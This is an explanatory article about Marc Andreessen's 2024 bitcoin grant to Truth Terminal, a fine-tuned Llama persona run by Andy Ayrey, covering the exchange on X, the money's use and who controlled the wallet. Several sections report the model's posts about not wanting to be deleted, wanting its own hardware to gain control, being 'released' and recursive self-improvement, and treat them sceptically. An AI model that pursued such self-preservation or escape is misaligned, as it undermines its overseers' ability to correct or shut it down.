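# Marc Andreessen's 2024 Bitcoin grant to the Truth Terminal AI account

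## The investor, the developer and the AI account before July 2024

In July 2024 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave about $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X. The account's posts were written by a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, approved the posts before they appeared. The episode became much better known that October, when an outsider created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) and Truth Terminal endorsed it.

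### Marc Andreessen

Andreessen, born in 1971, made his name with web browsers. While at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, an early browser that showed pictures and text on the same page. He later co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen*, the biography on the website of his firm, a16z. Hewlett-Packard later bought Opsware, another company he co-founded, for $1.6 billion.

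In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies. Fortune's *Marc Andreessen* profile names Airbnb, Stripe and GitHub among the companies it has backed and puts its assets at $44 billion. The firm launched a $2.2 billion cryptocurrency fund in 2021 and a $4.5 billion one in 2022. A payment in bitcoin was therefore not unusual for Andreessen, and $50,000 was a very small sum in his line of work.

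He was also an outspoken advocate of AI. In June 2023 he published an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he called the fear of unregulated AI a moral panic. In October 2023 he published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,200 words long, on his firm's website. It argues that technology drives nearly all growth in human welfare, that free markets are the best way to develop it, and that AI can speed up the solution of almost every other problem. Many readers took it as a manifesto for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement that developed on X and whose supporters want faster AI development with as little regulation as possible.

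Andreessen has sat on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, since June 2008, according to Meta's *Leadership and governance* page. Ayrey built Truth Terminal from a language model made by Meta. The connection looks incidental, since Meta lets outside developers download and alter the model.

### Andy Ayrey and the Infinite Backrooms

In The Information, Burt Helm describes Ayrey as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand who liked to tinker with language models and see what he could build. *Truth Terminal*, a podcast episode summary (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), calls him an "AI researcher". That label suits him better from 2025, by which time he had a research lab called Upward Spiral. Before the grant, the Truth Terminal account was closer to a hobby or an art project.

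Truth Terminal grew out of an earlier project. In March 2024 Ayrey put up a website, later known as the Infinite Backrooms, on which two copies of Claude 3 Opus, a model from the AI company Anthropic, exchanged messages endlessly with no person taking part. *Slop World* (2025), published in Mike Solana's newsletter Pirate Wires, explains that Ayrey had primed one copy with talk of consciousness and self-awareness and instructed the other to imitate a computer. The site collected about 9,000 conversations. By Ayrey's account, about a third of them drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism, and others became stranger.

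Ayrey got these results by prompting, which means writing instructions and opening text for the model to continue. Prompting does not change the model. To do that, he would have needed its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it writes. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, but Meta releases those of its Llama models, which made Truth Terminal possible.

### Truth Terminal

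Truth Terminal was a persona that began posting on X as @truth_terminal on 17 June 2024. It ran on a Llama model that Ayrey had trained further on his own conversations with AI systems, so its writing somewhat resembled his. Know Your Meme's *Truth-terminal* entry records the first post: "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths." Later posts mixed philosophical musing, crude jokes and remarks about being a machine.

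Goatse is an obscene image that early web users tricked one another into opening. Ayrey traced the account's fixation on it to the Infinite Backrooms, where the two copies of Claude had invented a mock religion around the image. Know Your Meme dates the account's first post about Goatse to 7 July 2024, one day before Andreessen's first public post about the account.

The further training that Ayrey did is called fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, divides model development into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text through a simple task, such as predicting the next word. In post-training, the developers teach it to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. A model that has only been pre-trained, called a base model, makes a poor assistant. In an example from Pirate Wires, someone asks a base model for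 help with homework and gets back "I have to get it done tonight", because that is a likely next line in a conversation between students.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a new collection of text. For each passage in the collection, the training program has the model predict each next word, compares the prediction with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. The program doesn't check whether a passage is true or typical of its author. If one kind of passage appears ten times as often as another, it has about ten times as much influence on the weights.

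The technique was not new by 2024. A year earlier, Willison's *Replacing my best friends* had pointed to a hobbyist who extracted chat messages from a Mac and fine-tuned a model on them to simulate the conversations. Ayrey similarly wanted a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude when he was not there. By his own account, he made a mistake in the code. According to Pirate Wires, the program oversampled the moments when he had said something that made Claude refuse, so most of the training text was Ayrey at his most provocative. *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* (Siwei Guai Guai, July 2024) also reports that Ayrey suspected oversampling, but of certain subjects: explorations of the mind, a foul-mouthed journalist from the comic *Transmetropolitan*, and internet subcultures. The two versions are compatible, and Ayrey is the only source for both.

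He needed little text to do it. In an interview with Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, Ayrey put the amount at "maybe 500 megabytes" (Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four characters per token, 500 megabytes is about 125 million tokens. Meta used more than 15 trillion in pre-training, about 120,000 times as many. The model's language ability and most of its knowledge of the world therefore came from Meta's training, while Ayrey's gave it its voice and preoccupations.

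### Which Llama it was

Accounts differ on which model Truth Terminal used. Siwei Guai Guai, writing on 20 July 2024, names the base version of Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. Several later retellings name Llama 3.1. Agnew says only "Llama 70b", which fits either.

Meta's release dates mostly settle which Llama model the account used. Meta (2024) announced Llama 3, including the 70-billion version, on 18 April 2024, two months before Truth Terminal's first post. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) came out on 23 July, 36 days after the first post and two weeks after the grant. Unless Ayrey had private access to an unreleased model, the account could not have run on Llama 3.1 when Andreessen dealt with it, so only the July report can be right. Ayrey may have moved the persona to the newer model later in the year, which would explain why later reports name it. Writers may also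 have been careless, since Llama 3.1 was already out when the GOAT coin drew many of them to the story.

Llama generated the account's posts, but Know Your Meme wrongly describes Truth Terminal as a Claude 3 chatbot. The confusion is understandable, because much of the training text came from conversations with Claude, and Truth Terminal and Claude exchanged messages after the training.

The choice of a base model affected how the account sounded. Meta also offered a version of Llama 3 70B post-trained to answer like a polite assistant. If the July report is correct, Ayrey started from the base version and trained it on his chat logs instead. A reader who knew only ChatGPT could easily think the model had escaped its controls, when it had never received that assistant training.

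### How small the account was

Ayrey has said that Truth Terminal had about 40 followers when Andreessen came across it. The Information reports that the account had "only a few dozen" followers early on, and Pirate Wires reports that Andreessen was among the first few dozen. The same article says the account reached 8,000 followers in its first week online.

These figures can all be true only if Andreessen began following very early, and the chronology in Pirate Wires seems unreliable. It puts the account's launch in July and the negotiation over money within the first week, but the first post dates from 17 June and the public exchange with Andreessen began three weeks later, on 8 July. Perhaps by "first week" Ayrey meant the week when Andreessen's attention arrived, in which case that attention brought the 8,000 followers. Walker (2024), in *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial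 Intelligence LLM $50,000*, wrote on 10 July that the account's following had grown steadily among e/acc accounts and AI enthusiasts, but gave no number.

X displays an account's current follower count but not past counts, so the small numbers probably come from Ayrey's memory. "A few dozen" is a reasonable description of the account's following when Andreessen first followed it, but it is uncertain whether that was still accurate the day before the grant. Either way, the account was obscure, and its audience came largely from the part of X where people admired the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

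### Bitcoin wallets and grants

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank at its centre. Thousands of computers keep copies of a shared list of payments, the blockchain, and check every new payment against it. To take part, a person needs a wallet, which consists of an address (a string of letters and digits that works like an account number) and a private key (a secret number that authorises spending).

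Wallet software picks the private key at random from roughly 10^77 possibilities, uses it to calculate a second number, the public key, and converts that into the address. Each step takes a computer a fraction of a second, but reversing them was far beyond any computer of 2024. An owner can therefore publish the address without exposing the private key. Truth Terminal's address appeared in a post on X, and Andreessen sent the bitcoin to it on 9 July, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*.

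Spending requires the private key. The holder uses it to produce a signature for one particular payment, and the computers on the network test whether the signature matches. They do not check the holder's name and have no way to do so. If two people hold copies of the same key, either can spend everything in the wallet without the other's consent. Whoever holds the key therefore controls the money, whatever name the wallet goes by. This is also true of a wallet said to belong to an AI persona, because some person or piece of software has to hold the key, and whoever runs the software can usually read it.

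The blockchain is public, so anyone can look up an address in this on-chain record and see how much came in or went out, and when. Protos describes people watching Truth Terminal's bitcoin wallet for three months after the payment, curious whether the AI would find a way to make more money. But the on-chain record does not show who signed a payment or who suggested it, and once coins reach an exchange or a shop, it does not show what they paid for.

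Andreessen's payment was a grant, which gives the giver no ownership, repayment or share of profits, and no vote on how a company receiving it is run. His venture capital firm ordinarily buys stakes in companies. If a venture capitalist pays $50,000 for 5 per cent of a company that later sells for $100 million, the stake brings in $5 million, assuming that no later investors have diluted it.

A grant also requires much less of the recipient than an investment. An investor needs something to own and a counterpart who can sign a contract. In July 2024 Truth Terminal was a model, a persona and an X account, all controlled by Ayrey, and was neither a company nor a legal person. A bitcoin grant needed only an address. Siwei Guai Guai reports that during the exchange Andreessen offered to help with a donation rather than an investment. On those terms, the payment gave him no stake in the model,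 the persona or the coin that a stranger created three months later.

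## How the request was made and became a $50,000 grant

The public exchange between Andreessen and Truth Terminal lasted less than two days, from 8 to 10 July 2024. The order of most steps is known because they took place in open posts and replies on X, though Andreessen and Ayrey may also have exchanged private messages. Much of the exchange was joking, but Andreessen did send the money at the end.

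### From $5 million to "FREE @truth_terminal"

Ayrey had asked the model what it would do with $5 million, and on 8 July he posted an image of its answer. According to Siwei Guai Guai, the answer began fairly sensibly, with shares, property and an AI lab devoted to existential hope, then moved on to a film about the "goatse singularity" and an enormous party. The goatse singularity, a running joke on the account, combined the obscene image with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence is beyond human control. Ayrey commented that the model was still imprisoned because it had a filthy mind and could not stay serious for more than three seconds.

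Andreessen shared that post 71 minutes later and added two words, which Know Your Meme quotes as "FREE @truth_terminal".

Truth Terminal replied with mock amazement that Andreessen had started a liberation movement on its behalf. Know Your Meme describes this reply as a repeat of the $5 million plan. Siwei Guai Guai instead gives a figure of $5 billion and breaks it down: $1 billion each for an AI lab, a biology lab and an investment fund for freaks, and $2 billion for land and reforestation. Those sums add up to $5 billion, so Know Your Meme probably treated the image and the reply as one. In the reply, Truth Terminal also said it wanted to buy Andreessen, although it had already allocated all the imaginary money. In answer to another user, the account valued Andreessen at $20 billion.

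Ayrey joined in immediately. Before anyone had mentioned a grant, he announced that he had prepared a bitcoin wallet for Truth Terminal so that it could pursue property, AI safety research and the purchase of Marc Andreessen.

### From a purchase to a grant

In its next post on the subject, Truth Terminal wrote, "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me". Andreessen had written two words and, as far as the public posts show, had not offered to buy anything. The model had made up the acquisition talks, and Andreessen played along.

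Truth Terminal turned down the imaginary offer in the same post. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, a news report from that week, quotes Truth Terminal's proposed alternative, a "mandate" that its intentions "are to be respected". Andreessen answered, "I thought you wanted to buy me". Truth Terminal then dropped the idea of buying him and proposed that he take on "an obligation to release me or someone equally as good as open source".

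Open source here meant publishing the model's weights, as Meta does with Llama. Under the arrangement Siwei Guai Guai describes, Andreessen would be able to freeze the model's behaviour when he found that useful. But if anyone locked the model away, an open version would come out automatically, so that he could not silence it for output he disliked. An owner cannot recall weights once other people have copied them, so the threat would have had some force.

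Truth Terminal was asking Andreessen, who did not own it, for something only Ayrey could provide. Ayrey had the weights and could have published them at any time within the terms of Meta's licence, without a purchase or a grant.

Andreessen did not pursue the proposal. He suggested a "grant instead of an investment" and asked what Truth Terminal needed to fulfil its goals. It listed a computer of its own, more fine-tuning, a financial reserve, a little money for Ayrey, and a plan to launch a crypto token. Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. He asked for the wallet address, sent the money and wrote that he looked forward to updates. Ayrey confirmed that the money had arrived.

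The list of "terms" set out needs and plans and committed Andreessen to very little. In earlier posts, Truth Terminal had pressed for a mandate and an obligation to release it, but neither became part of the grant.

It is unclear when Truth Terminal wrote its much-quoted statement that it did not object to earning money, so long as the method was "aligned with my core goals". Pirate Wires presents this as a cautious acceptance of the $50,000. Siwei Guai Guai, writing only ten days after the events, places it in the list, before Andreessen had named a sum. The earlier position is more likely, since the list already discussed making money from a token. The order matters because the statement would be part of a pitch if it came before the offer, but a condition on taking the money if it came after. Pirate Wires may also have meant the general offer of a grant, in which case the two accounts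 agree.

### When each post appeared

The time of a post on X can be worked out from the long number at the end of its web address. X builds that number from a count of milliseconds, followed by 22 binary digits that identify the machine that issued it and distinguish posts made in the same millisecond. Dividing by 2^22, which is 4,194,304, and dropping the remainder removes those last digits. X's count starts in November 2010, while computers ordinarily count from the start of 1970, so the formula adds the difference:

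milliseconds since 1970 = floor(post number / 2^22) + 1,288,834,974,657

Andreessen's offer of $50,000 is post number 1810840616835895625. The calculation runs as follows:

- 1,810,840,616,835,895,625 / 4,194,304 = 431,738,046,845, after dropping the remainder.
- 431,738,046,845 + 1,288,834,974,657 = 1,720,573,021,502 milliseconds since the start of 1970.
- Midnight at the start of 10 July 2024, in UTC (the world's reference time), was 1,720,569,600,000 milliseconds after the start of 1970.
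- The difference is 3,421,502 milliseconds, or 57 minutes and 1.5 seconds.

Andreessen therefore made the offer at 00:57 UTC on 10 July. The same method dates three other posts.

| Post | UTC | New York | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayrey's $5 million image | 8 July, 06:19 | 8 July, 02:19 | 8 July, 18:19 |
| Andreessen's "FREE @truth_terminal" | 8 July, 07:31 | 8 July, 03:31 | 8 July, 19:31 |
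| Truth Terminal's list | 9 July, 10:34 | 9 July, 06:34 | 9 July, 22:34 |
| Andreessen's $50,000 offer | 10 July, 00:57 | 9 July, 20:57 | 10 July, 12:57 |

The offer came 42 hours and 37 minutes after the image. It came more than 14 hours after the list, so Andreessen had time to think about it.

Some sources date the grant to 9 July and others to 10 July because, as the table shows, Andreessen made the offer when it was Tuesday evening in New York and already Wednesday in Asia and New Zealand. Walker, writing on the afternoon of 10 July US Eastern time, put the grant on the previous evening. Protos also gives 9 July, while Siwei Guai Guai gives 10 July. International Business Times puts the whole conversation on Wednesday, but the list went up on Tuesday in both New York and New Zealand.

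Time zones probably also explain a smaller disagreement. Know Your Meme dates the post about "buying me and releasing me" to 8 July, but Siwei Guai Guai dates the reply before it to 9 July. If Know Your Meme used US Eastern time and Siwei Guai Guai used Chinese time, both can be right, and the "buying me" post would have appeared between 16:00 UTC on 8 July and 04:00 UTC on 9 July. Andreessen asked about a grant after that post and before the list at 10:34.

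Know Your Meme dates the account's first post about Goatse to 7 July, and the post's ID number puts it at 01:15 UTC on 8 July. The post was about six hours old when Andreessen called for the model's freedom.

### The amount

Andreessen sent 0.86643115 bitcoin, according to Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion*, a Daily Dot article from October 2024. At $50,000, that implies a price of about $57,700 per bitcoin:

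$50,000 / 0.86643115 = $57,708

A bitcoin divides into 100 million parts, so an ordinary payment can have at most eight decimal places. The uneven amount suggests that Andreessen or his software converted $50,000 to bitcoin at the price at the time. If he had chosen the amount in bitcoin, he would more likely have sent 0.85 or 0.9.

Ettinger values the payment at "just over $50,000", while other accounts say $50,000. The difference is trivial, since the on-chain record gives the amount in bitcoin, not dollars, and a $100 change in the price of bitcoin would have changed the payment's value by about $87.

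### How the posts presented the request

Truth Terminal's posts presented it as a captive, but in this exchange Ayrey and Andreessen used that language first. Ayrey described the model as imprisoned, Andreessen called for its freedom, and Truth Terminal then posted about its release. A language model given text about a prisoner and a campaign to free him is likely to produce more of the same.

The theme predated the exchange, though. According to Pirate Wires, the model had already produced text about not wanting to be deleted and about getting onto other computers before it had an X account. Ayrey supposedly gave it the account so that it could plead its case. This version comes from an interview published the following March with Ayrey, who is a good storyteller and has an interest in the character he made. Even if it is accurate, the posts are weak evidence that the model had any lasting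 wish to be free, because Ayrey had trained it on his own conversations, put it in a situation where pleading made sense, and approved the results.

Its demands were also inconsistent. Walker quotes a post in which Truth Terminal called itself "a being, of sorts" and demanded protection from, among other things, "tokenisation" and "commodification". Yet the list sent to Andreessen included a proposal for a token that would divide ownership of the model. Siwei Guai Guai reports the reasoning that having many owners would prevent any one of them from taking control. A person could perhaps hold both views, objecting to being turned into a product by others while wanting to issue a token on his own terms, but a model's posts need not be consistent with each other.

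The list was much more ordinary than the talk of liberation. A freelance programmer might also ask for a computer, some technical work and savings for hard times. The phrase "a CPU to call my own" (a CPU is a computer's main processor) adds a little pathos to an ordinary request. On 8 July the model was spending an imaginary $5 million, then $5 billion, but the priced items in the list came to between $30,000 and $45,000. Andreessen brought the figure down by asking a practical question. The earlier sums may still have made the list look reasonable, as in the old bargaining trick of opening with an absurd figure and then settling for a modest one.

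The post also asked for money for Ayrey. Ettinger quotes the line "my creator could also use a little bit of money as a stipend". The post explained that he had been looking after the model for a while and deserved "a token of appreciation". This presented Ayrey as a loyal carer whom the model wished to reward, although he had made the model, ran it and approved its replies. He therefore approved a post asking for money for himself, but he did so in full view of the donor, who could judge the request for himself.

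Truth Terminal and Andreessen both wrote as if they were negotiating a business deal. Truth Terminal refused a purchase, asked for a mandate, proposed an obligation, and flattered Andreessen, calling him an ideal benefactor and a good-hearted person, according to Siwei Guai Guai. Andreessen declared the terms acceptable. His question had also invited a familiar kind of text. Grant applications are common on the internet, and much like Truth Terminal's answer, they contain a statement of purpose, a budget and some gratitude.

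### Who asked whom

Ayrey brought up money by asking the model about $5 million, then published its answer. Ayrey also announced a wallet. Andreessen then brought up a grant and asked what the model needed, and the model replied with an itemised request. This order of posts doesn't support the common account that an AI asked a billionaire for money and got it, or the claim in *Truth Terminal*, a retelling reposted by Coinlive, that the robot "suddenly" wanted to raise funds in July 2024.

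Andreessen also chose the sum. Truth Terminal's list did not ask for $50,000, though that was a plausible total, since some items, including the computer and Ayrey's stipend, had no price.

His own firm's October 2024 summary of his podcast with Horowitz says that Andreessen "decided to grant it $50,000 in Bitcoin", but omits the list and everything before it. The summary also wrongly claims that the funding sparked Truth Terminal's ambition to launch a token. The token was already in the list, which Truth Terminal posted 14 hours before Andreessen offered the $50,000.

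The account also played an active part. Siwei Guai Guai reads its $5 billion reply, which appeared directly under Andreessen's post, as a hint that he should send money. But the hint was a joke about a sum that nobody would send. In short, Ayrey and his model joked publicly about having money, and Andreessen turned the joke into a real request by asking for a budget.

### "Escape into the wild"

In October 2024, when the GOAT coin made the story famous, the grant was summed up in a widely read thread by AISafetyMemes, an X account that posts about the dangers of AI. Ettinger quotes the thread's claim that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild".

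None of the posts from the July exchange that Know Your Meme, International Business Times, Walker and Siwei Guai Guai quote or describe contains those words. Truth Terminal posted a great deal, so it may have used them elsewhere, but they do not appear in the known request for money. Walker's headline of 10 July had already come close, with "Free Itself" in quotation marks. The article says, more mildly, that the grant was meant to let the account pursue its projects and remain independent.

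The phrase had some basis. Truth Terminal did post about its release, and Siwei Guai Guai reports that the model was running on servers rented from Amazon and had told Ayrey it wanted its own hardware in order to gain control. But a computer bought for the model would still have belonged to a person, who could have switched it off. An open-source release, which Andreessen's grant did not require, would have fit the phrase better because copies could then have run on strangers' machines beyond Ayrey's reach.

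Truth Terminal also produced text against its own release. In a conversation that Siwei Guai Guai describes, the model's output discussed what would happen if it had unlimited computing power and no human supervision. The text described this as very dangerous and recommended against it for the time being. This was followed by a request for Ayrey's opinion, since he was the one keeping the model in a box.

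## What the money was for and what it bought

Truth Terminal's list of 9 July was the closest thing the grant had to a budget. Besides the unpriced computer and stipend for Ayrey, it asked for $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". International Business Times and Ettinger give the same ranges:

- At the low end, $10,000 + $20,000 = $30,000, which leaves $20,000 of Andreessen's $50,000.
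- At the high end, $15,000 + $30,000 = $45,000, which leaves $5,000.

The computer and the stipend therefore had to come out of the remaining $5,000 to $20,000. Siwei Guai Guai, however, counts the stipend as part of the "financial security" item, in which case the whole remainder could have gone toward the computer.

The reserve was two thirds of the priced total at both ends of the range. International Business Times reports that it was Truth Terminal's safeguard in case something impaired its ability to make money. Andreessen accepted a plan that could leave 40 to 60 per cent of his grant unspent, so a large balance months later would have been consistent with it.

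The fine-tuning estimate looks generous. Ayrey's original training text came to about 125 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token:

6 × 70 billion × 125 million ≈ 5.3 × 10^19 operations

A data-centre graphics processor of 2024, doing perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would have needed about 36 hours for one pass through the text. At around $4 an hour to rent, that would have cost about $150. Real projects cost more, because a model of this size needs several processors at once and first attempts often fail. Still, $10,000 would have paid for dozens of passes, and much of the money would presumably have gone on somebody's time, most likely Ayrey's.

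The computer was feasible too, though a CPU was the wrong part to ask for. Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the main constraint is memory. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes, while the best gaming cards of 2024 had 24. Compressing each weight to half a byte reduces the model to 35 gigabytes, which fits on two such cards, with some loss of quality. The remaining money could have paid for a machine like that.

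### The token and the other plans

The list also proposed a token, again without a price, that only people who had interacted enough with Truth Terminal could buy. International Business Times quotes the reasoning that only those with "a genuine interest in seeing me grow" could then "sabotage me later on". The rule would have controlled only the first sale, because buyers could have resold the token to anybody unless its code also blocked transfers.

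The plan was still vague three days later. On 12 July, according to Siwei Guai Guai, Truth Terminal posted that it did not want a pump and dump, in which promoters talk up a coin and sell their holdings to latecomers before the price collapses. Ayrey suggested two tokens, one called GOATC for self-indulgence and another for the persona's environmental side, and the model's reply favoured combining them. He was considering two blockchains, Solana and Base. Strangers had already issued imitation tokens on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin.

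After Andreessen made his offer, Truth Terminal also wrote that it would set up a server on Discord, a group chat service, and "pay some humans to help me out", as Walker reported the next day. Several apparently human accounts replied to ask for work.

Walker also interviewed the account for Know Your Meme. When asked about the money, it said it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about Goatse and then campaign to make him prime minister of New Zealand. It put the chances at better than 50 per cent.

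Ettinger quotes a conversation from the Infinite Backrooms that contains a longer set of goals. In it, Truth Terminal introduced itself as the recipient of a $50,000 grant "to scale up" and listed seven aims, beginning with "recursive self improvement" (an AI repeatedly making itself more capable) and more computing power. Next came a token launch to raise $5 million for odd films and memes. The remaining aims were fart jokes, forests and a lab for existential hope. Ettinger calls this the latest conversation on the site in mid-October, but it more likely dates from shortly after the grant, because it lists the account as having 8,500 followers and the account had 63,400 by mid-October.

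| Plan | When it came up | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Film about the goatse singularity, enormous party | 8 July, in the $5 million answer | Joke, before anyone had mentioned a grant |
| Billion-dollar labs, purchase of Andreessen | Reply to "FREE @truth_terminal" | Joke |
| Computer, fine-tuning, reserve, stipend, token | 9 July, in the list | Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" |
| Discord server, paid human helpers | After the offer, by 10 July | Practical, but not in the list as reported |
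| Silly songs, campaign for prime minister | 10 July, in answers to Walker | Joke |
| Yacht | 11 July | Joke, though Andreessen approved of it |
| $5 million token launch, films, lab, forests | Probably soon after the grant | Old jokes mixed with items from the list |

The last row shows how hard it is to tell jokes from plans in this material. The lab and the film began as ways to spend imaginary money, then returned as goals when the account had real money. As with the talk of release, their return is weak evidence that anyone meant to carry them out.

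On his podcast that October, Andreessen called the payment an unconditional grant for the bot's "various experiments", according to ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024). ChainCatcher's text is an English version of a Chinese translation, so its exact wording is unreliable. If the description is right, Ayrey could have ignored the list without breaking any agreement.

### The religion and the coin

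Some retellings describe a single, more striking purpose for the money. *Truth Terminal: A Reconstruction of Events*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the dangers of AI, opens by stating that Andreessen donated the bitcoin to Truth Terminal "to promote its religion, the Goatse Gospel".

The list doesn't support this, because none of the items in the July reports concerns a religion. The LessWrong post's later account of the exchange mentions a film, a cryptocurrency and staying "aligned with [its] core goals", which it lists as fart jokes, poetry and thinking about the goatse singularity. The post then infers that the model's real aim was to spread the gospel, probably because of its training data. Even if the model did have that aim, that does not show what Andreessen was paying for.

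The timing also counts against the religious version. The account first posted about Goatse, using the words "goatse_gospels", less than 48 hours before Andreessen offered the money. He had been following the account for longer than that. He recalled starting in late spring, though the account only opened on 17 June. It is fair to say that he knowingly supported an account that posted about Goatse, among many other things.

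The case that the money was for the coin is stronger, since the list Andreessen accepted included a token. According to the headline of Walker's article, Andreessen gave the money "To Launch A Goatse Memecoin". Walker is more careful in the article itself, reporting that the money was for computing, upgrades, the Discord server and helpers, and mentioning a token only as something the account had referred to several times.

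Creating a token did not require $50,000. Andreessen said on the podcast that some websites let people make a coin in a few clicks. A token with an engagement test would have needed custom software and perhaps a lawyer, so some of the grant might have gone towards building one. But Truth Terminal is not known to have launched any token in the three months after the grant, and an outsider created GOAT. The LessWrong post found only one mention in that period of a plan to launch a token, for a coin called TRUTH.

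The Information describes the gift as "an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project". This description fits the list much better than the other two accounts do, since most of the items would have kept the existing experiment running or improved it.

### The yacht

On 11 July (UTC), the day after the offer, Truth Terminal wrote to Ayrey that it wanted a yacht. Siwei Guai Guai reports that Ayrey answered that $50,000 would not buy one, and that the model wrote back asking whether any yachts cost less than that. Andreessen also replied, "There's nothing wrong with wanting a yacht" (translated back from Chinese).

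As far as is known, nobody bought a yacht, but the exchange shows how a purchase would have worked. The model produced a request, and Ayrey decided whether it was sensible. Andreessen, who had just given the money, did not object to a use that was not on the list. He was obviously joking, but a donor who cared about the budget would probably have mentioned the omission.

### The $1,000 image generator

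Only one purchase from the grant is known, and Andreessen is the only source for it. He said on the podcast that Truth Terminal began negotiating with Ayrey immediately after the money arrived. The model was obsessed with memes but could produce only text, so it offered Ayrey $1,000 to connect it to an image generator. Ayrey did the work, leaving $49,000. Coinlive's retelling gives the same two figures, which makes a translation error unlikely, but it isn't independent confirmation because both versions come from the same podcast.

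Truth Terminal's model got images from a separate program, an image generator that turns written descriptions into pictures. Ayrey built an API, a connection through which one program can send requests to another, to pass the model's descriptions to the generator. The generator then returned images that the account could post. A log reproduced in the LessWrong post shows a similar arrangement for posting on X, in which the model wrote a command containing the text of the post and, optionally, the web address of a picture.

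Andreessen said this software began with the model, which had hallucinated an "exocortex", an external brain connected to the internet that could act for it. Ayrey, he said, then started building the tools it had imagined. IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* quotes a similar account from Ayrey, an October 2024 post describing a language model that persuaded a human, through humour and charisma, to build tools for it. The model's text may well have influenced what Ayrey chose to build, but he was also a developer who enjoyed building such things and had just received money to do so.

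It is less clear that the model really paid Ayrey. Suppose that he controlled all $50,000 on the day it arrived. After the model "paid" him $1,000, he still controlled $50,000. The only difference was that he now regarded $1,000 as his own and $49,000 as Truth Terminal's. If he moved the $1,000 between bitcoin addresses, the on-chain record would show a transfer, but he would have controlled both addresses. A self-employed builder who moves money from a business account to a personal one is in much the same position.

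An ordinary sale needs two parties who can each refuse. Truth Terminal could generate a refusal, but it could not take its money to another programmer without Ayrey's permission or sue him if the image generator didn't work. Ayrey was both the seller and the person looking after the buyer's money. Under trust law, a trustee generally needs permission from the trust's terms, the beneficiaries or a court to sell something to the trust. In July 2024 the model was not a legal beneficiary of anything, so Ayrey was restrained only by his own sense of fairness and the people watching on X.

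Andreessen was open about all of this. In ChainCatcher's version, he said that the grant was in reality "equivalent to sending money to Andy", which would mean that Ayrey paid the $1,000 to himself. Coinlive reports the same admission in slightly different words.

That doesn't make the payment improper. Andreessen had accepted a list that included a stipend for Ayrey, and $1,000 is 2 per cent of the grant and a modest fee for a programming job. Ayrey may even have done some good by charging the persona for one job, because this implied that the other $49,000 was not simply his to spend. A private donation would not have required him to treat the money that way.

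### The remaining $49,000

Ayrey does not appear to have published an itemised account of the July money. On the podcast, more than three months after the grant, Andreessen mentioned only one purchase, the image generator, and said the model was fantasising about how to use the rest. It is not known whether Ayrey bought the computer, paid for more fine-tuning or drew another stipend.

Andreessen probably got the $49,000 figure by subtracting $1,000 from the original $50,000, not from an account balance. At the July price, $1,000 was about 0.0173 bitcoin, so a holder who spent that much and kept the rest in bitcoin would have had about 0.849 left. When the podcast came out on 22 October, a bitcoin cost about $67,000, and the remainder would have been worth nearly $57,000. It is also possible, but less likely, that someone had converted the bitcoin to dollars early on.

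Ettinger reports that whoever controlled the bitcoin wallet moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. People also move coins for safekeeping, so these transfers are not evidence of spending.

According to IQ.wiki, Ayrey disclosed in October 2024 that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT tokens, all of them gifts, and had not traded them. He also promised to leave Truth Terminal's token holdings alone until he had set up a transparent way of governing them. IQ.wiki records no figure from him for the bitcoin.

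By mid-October the July grant was a small part of Truth Terminal's money. Ettinger puts its separate wallet for Solana tokens at just under $500,000. He quotes a sceptic on X who pointed out that people had sent the tokens for free and that they weren't "trading profits from the original $50k". The headline of ChainCatcher's version, that the AI turned $50,000 into millions, is therefore wrong about how the money grew. The money for anything Ayrey bought for the project from October onwards could have come from the donated tokens instead of Andreessen's bitcoin.

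Nearly a year after the first grant, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced a second, this one from Andreessen's firm through its programme for open-source AI. The announcement named Ayrey as the recipient, with Truth Terminal's handle in brackets after his name, and gave the purpose as "exploring AI autonomy and cultural influence through semi-autonomous agents". It did not give the amount.

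## Who controlled the posts and the wallet

The model wrote Truth Terminal's posts, and Ayrey decided which ones appeared. Spending the Bitcoin required a private key, which a program that only writes text cannot use unless someone connects it to a wallet. Nobody is known to have done that in July 2024.

### From Andreessen's question to the published list

Truth Terminal's list of 9 July was a reply to a question from Andreessen on X. To get a reply, Ayrey's software had to copy the question into the model's context, the text it receives as input. According to ChainCatcher's version of Andreessen's podcast, Ayrey had also added a memory, which put earlier conversations into the context. Without it, the context would not have included the jokes about buying Andreessen.

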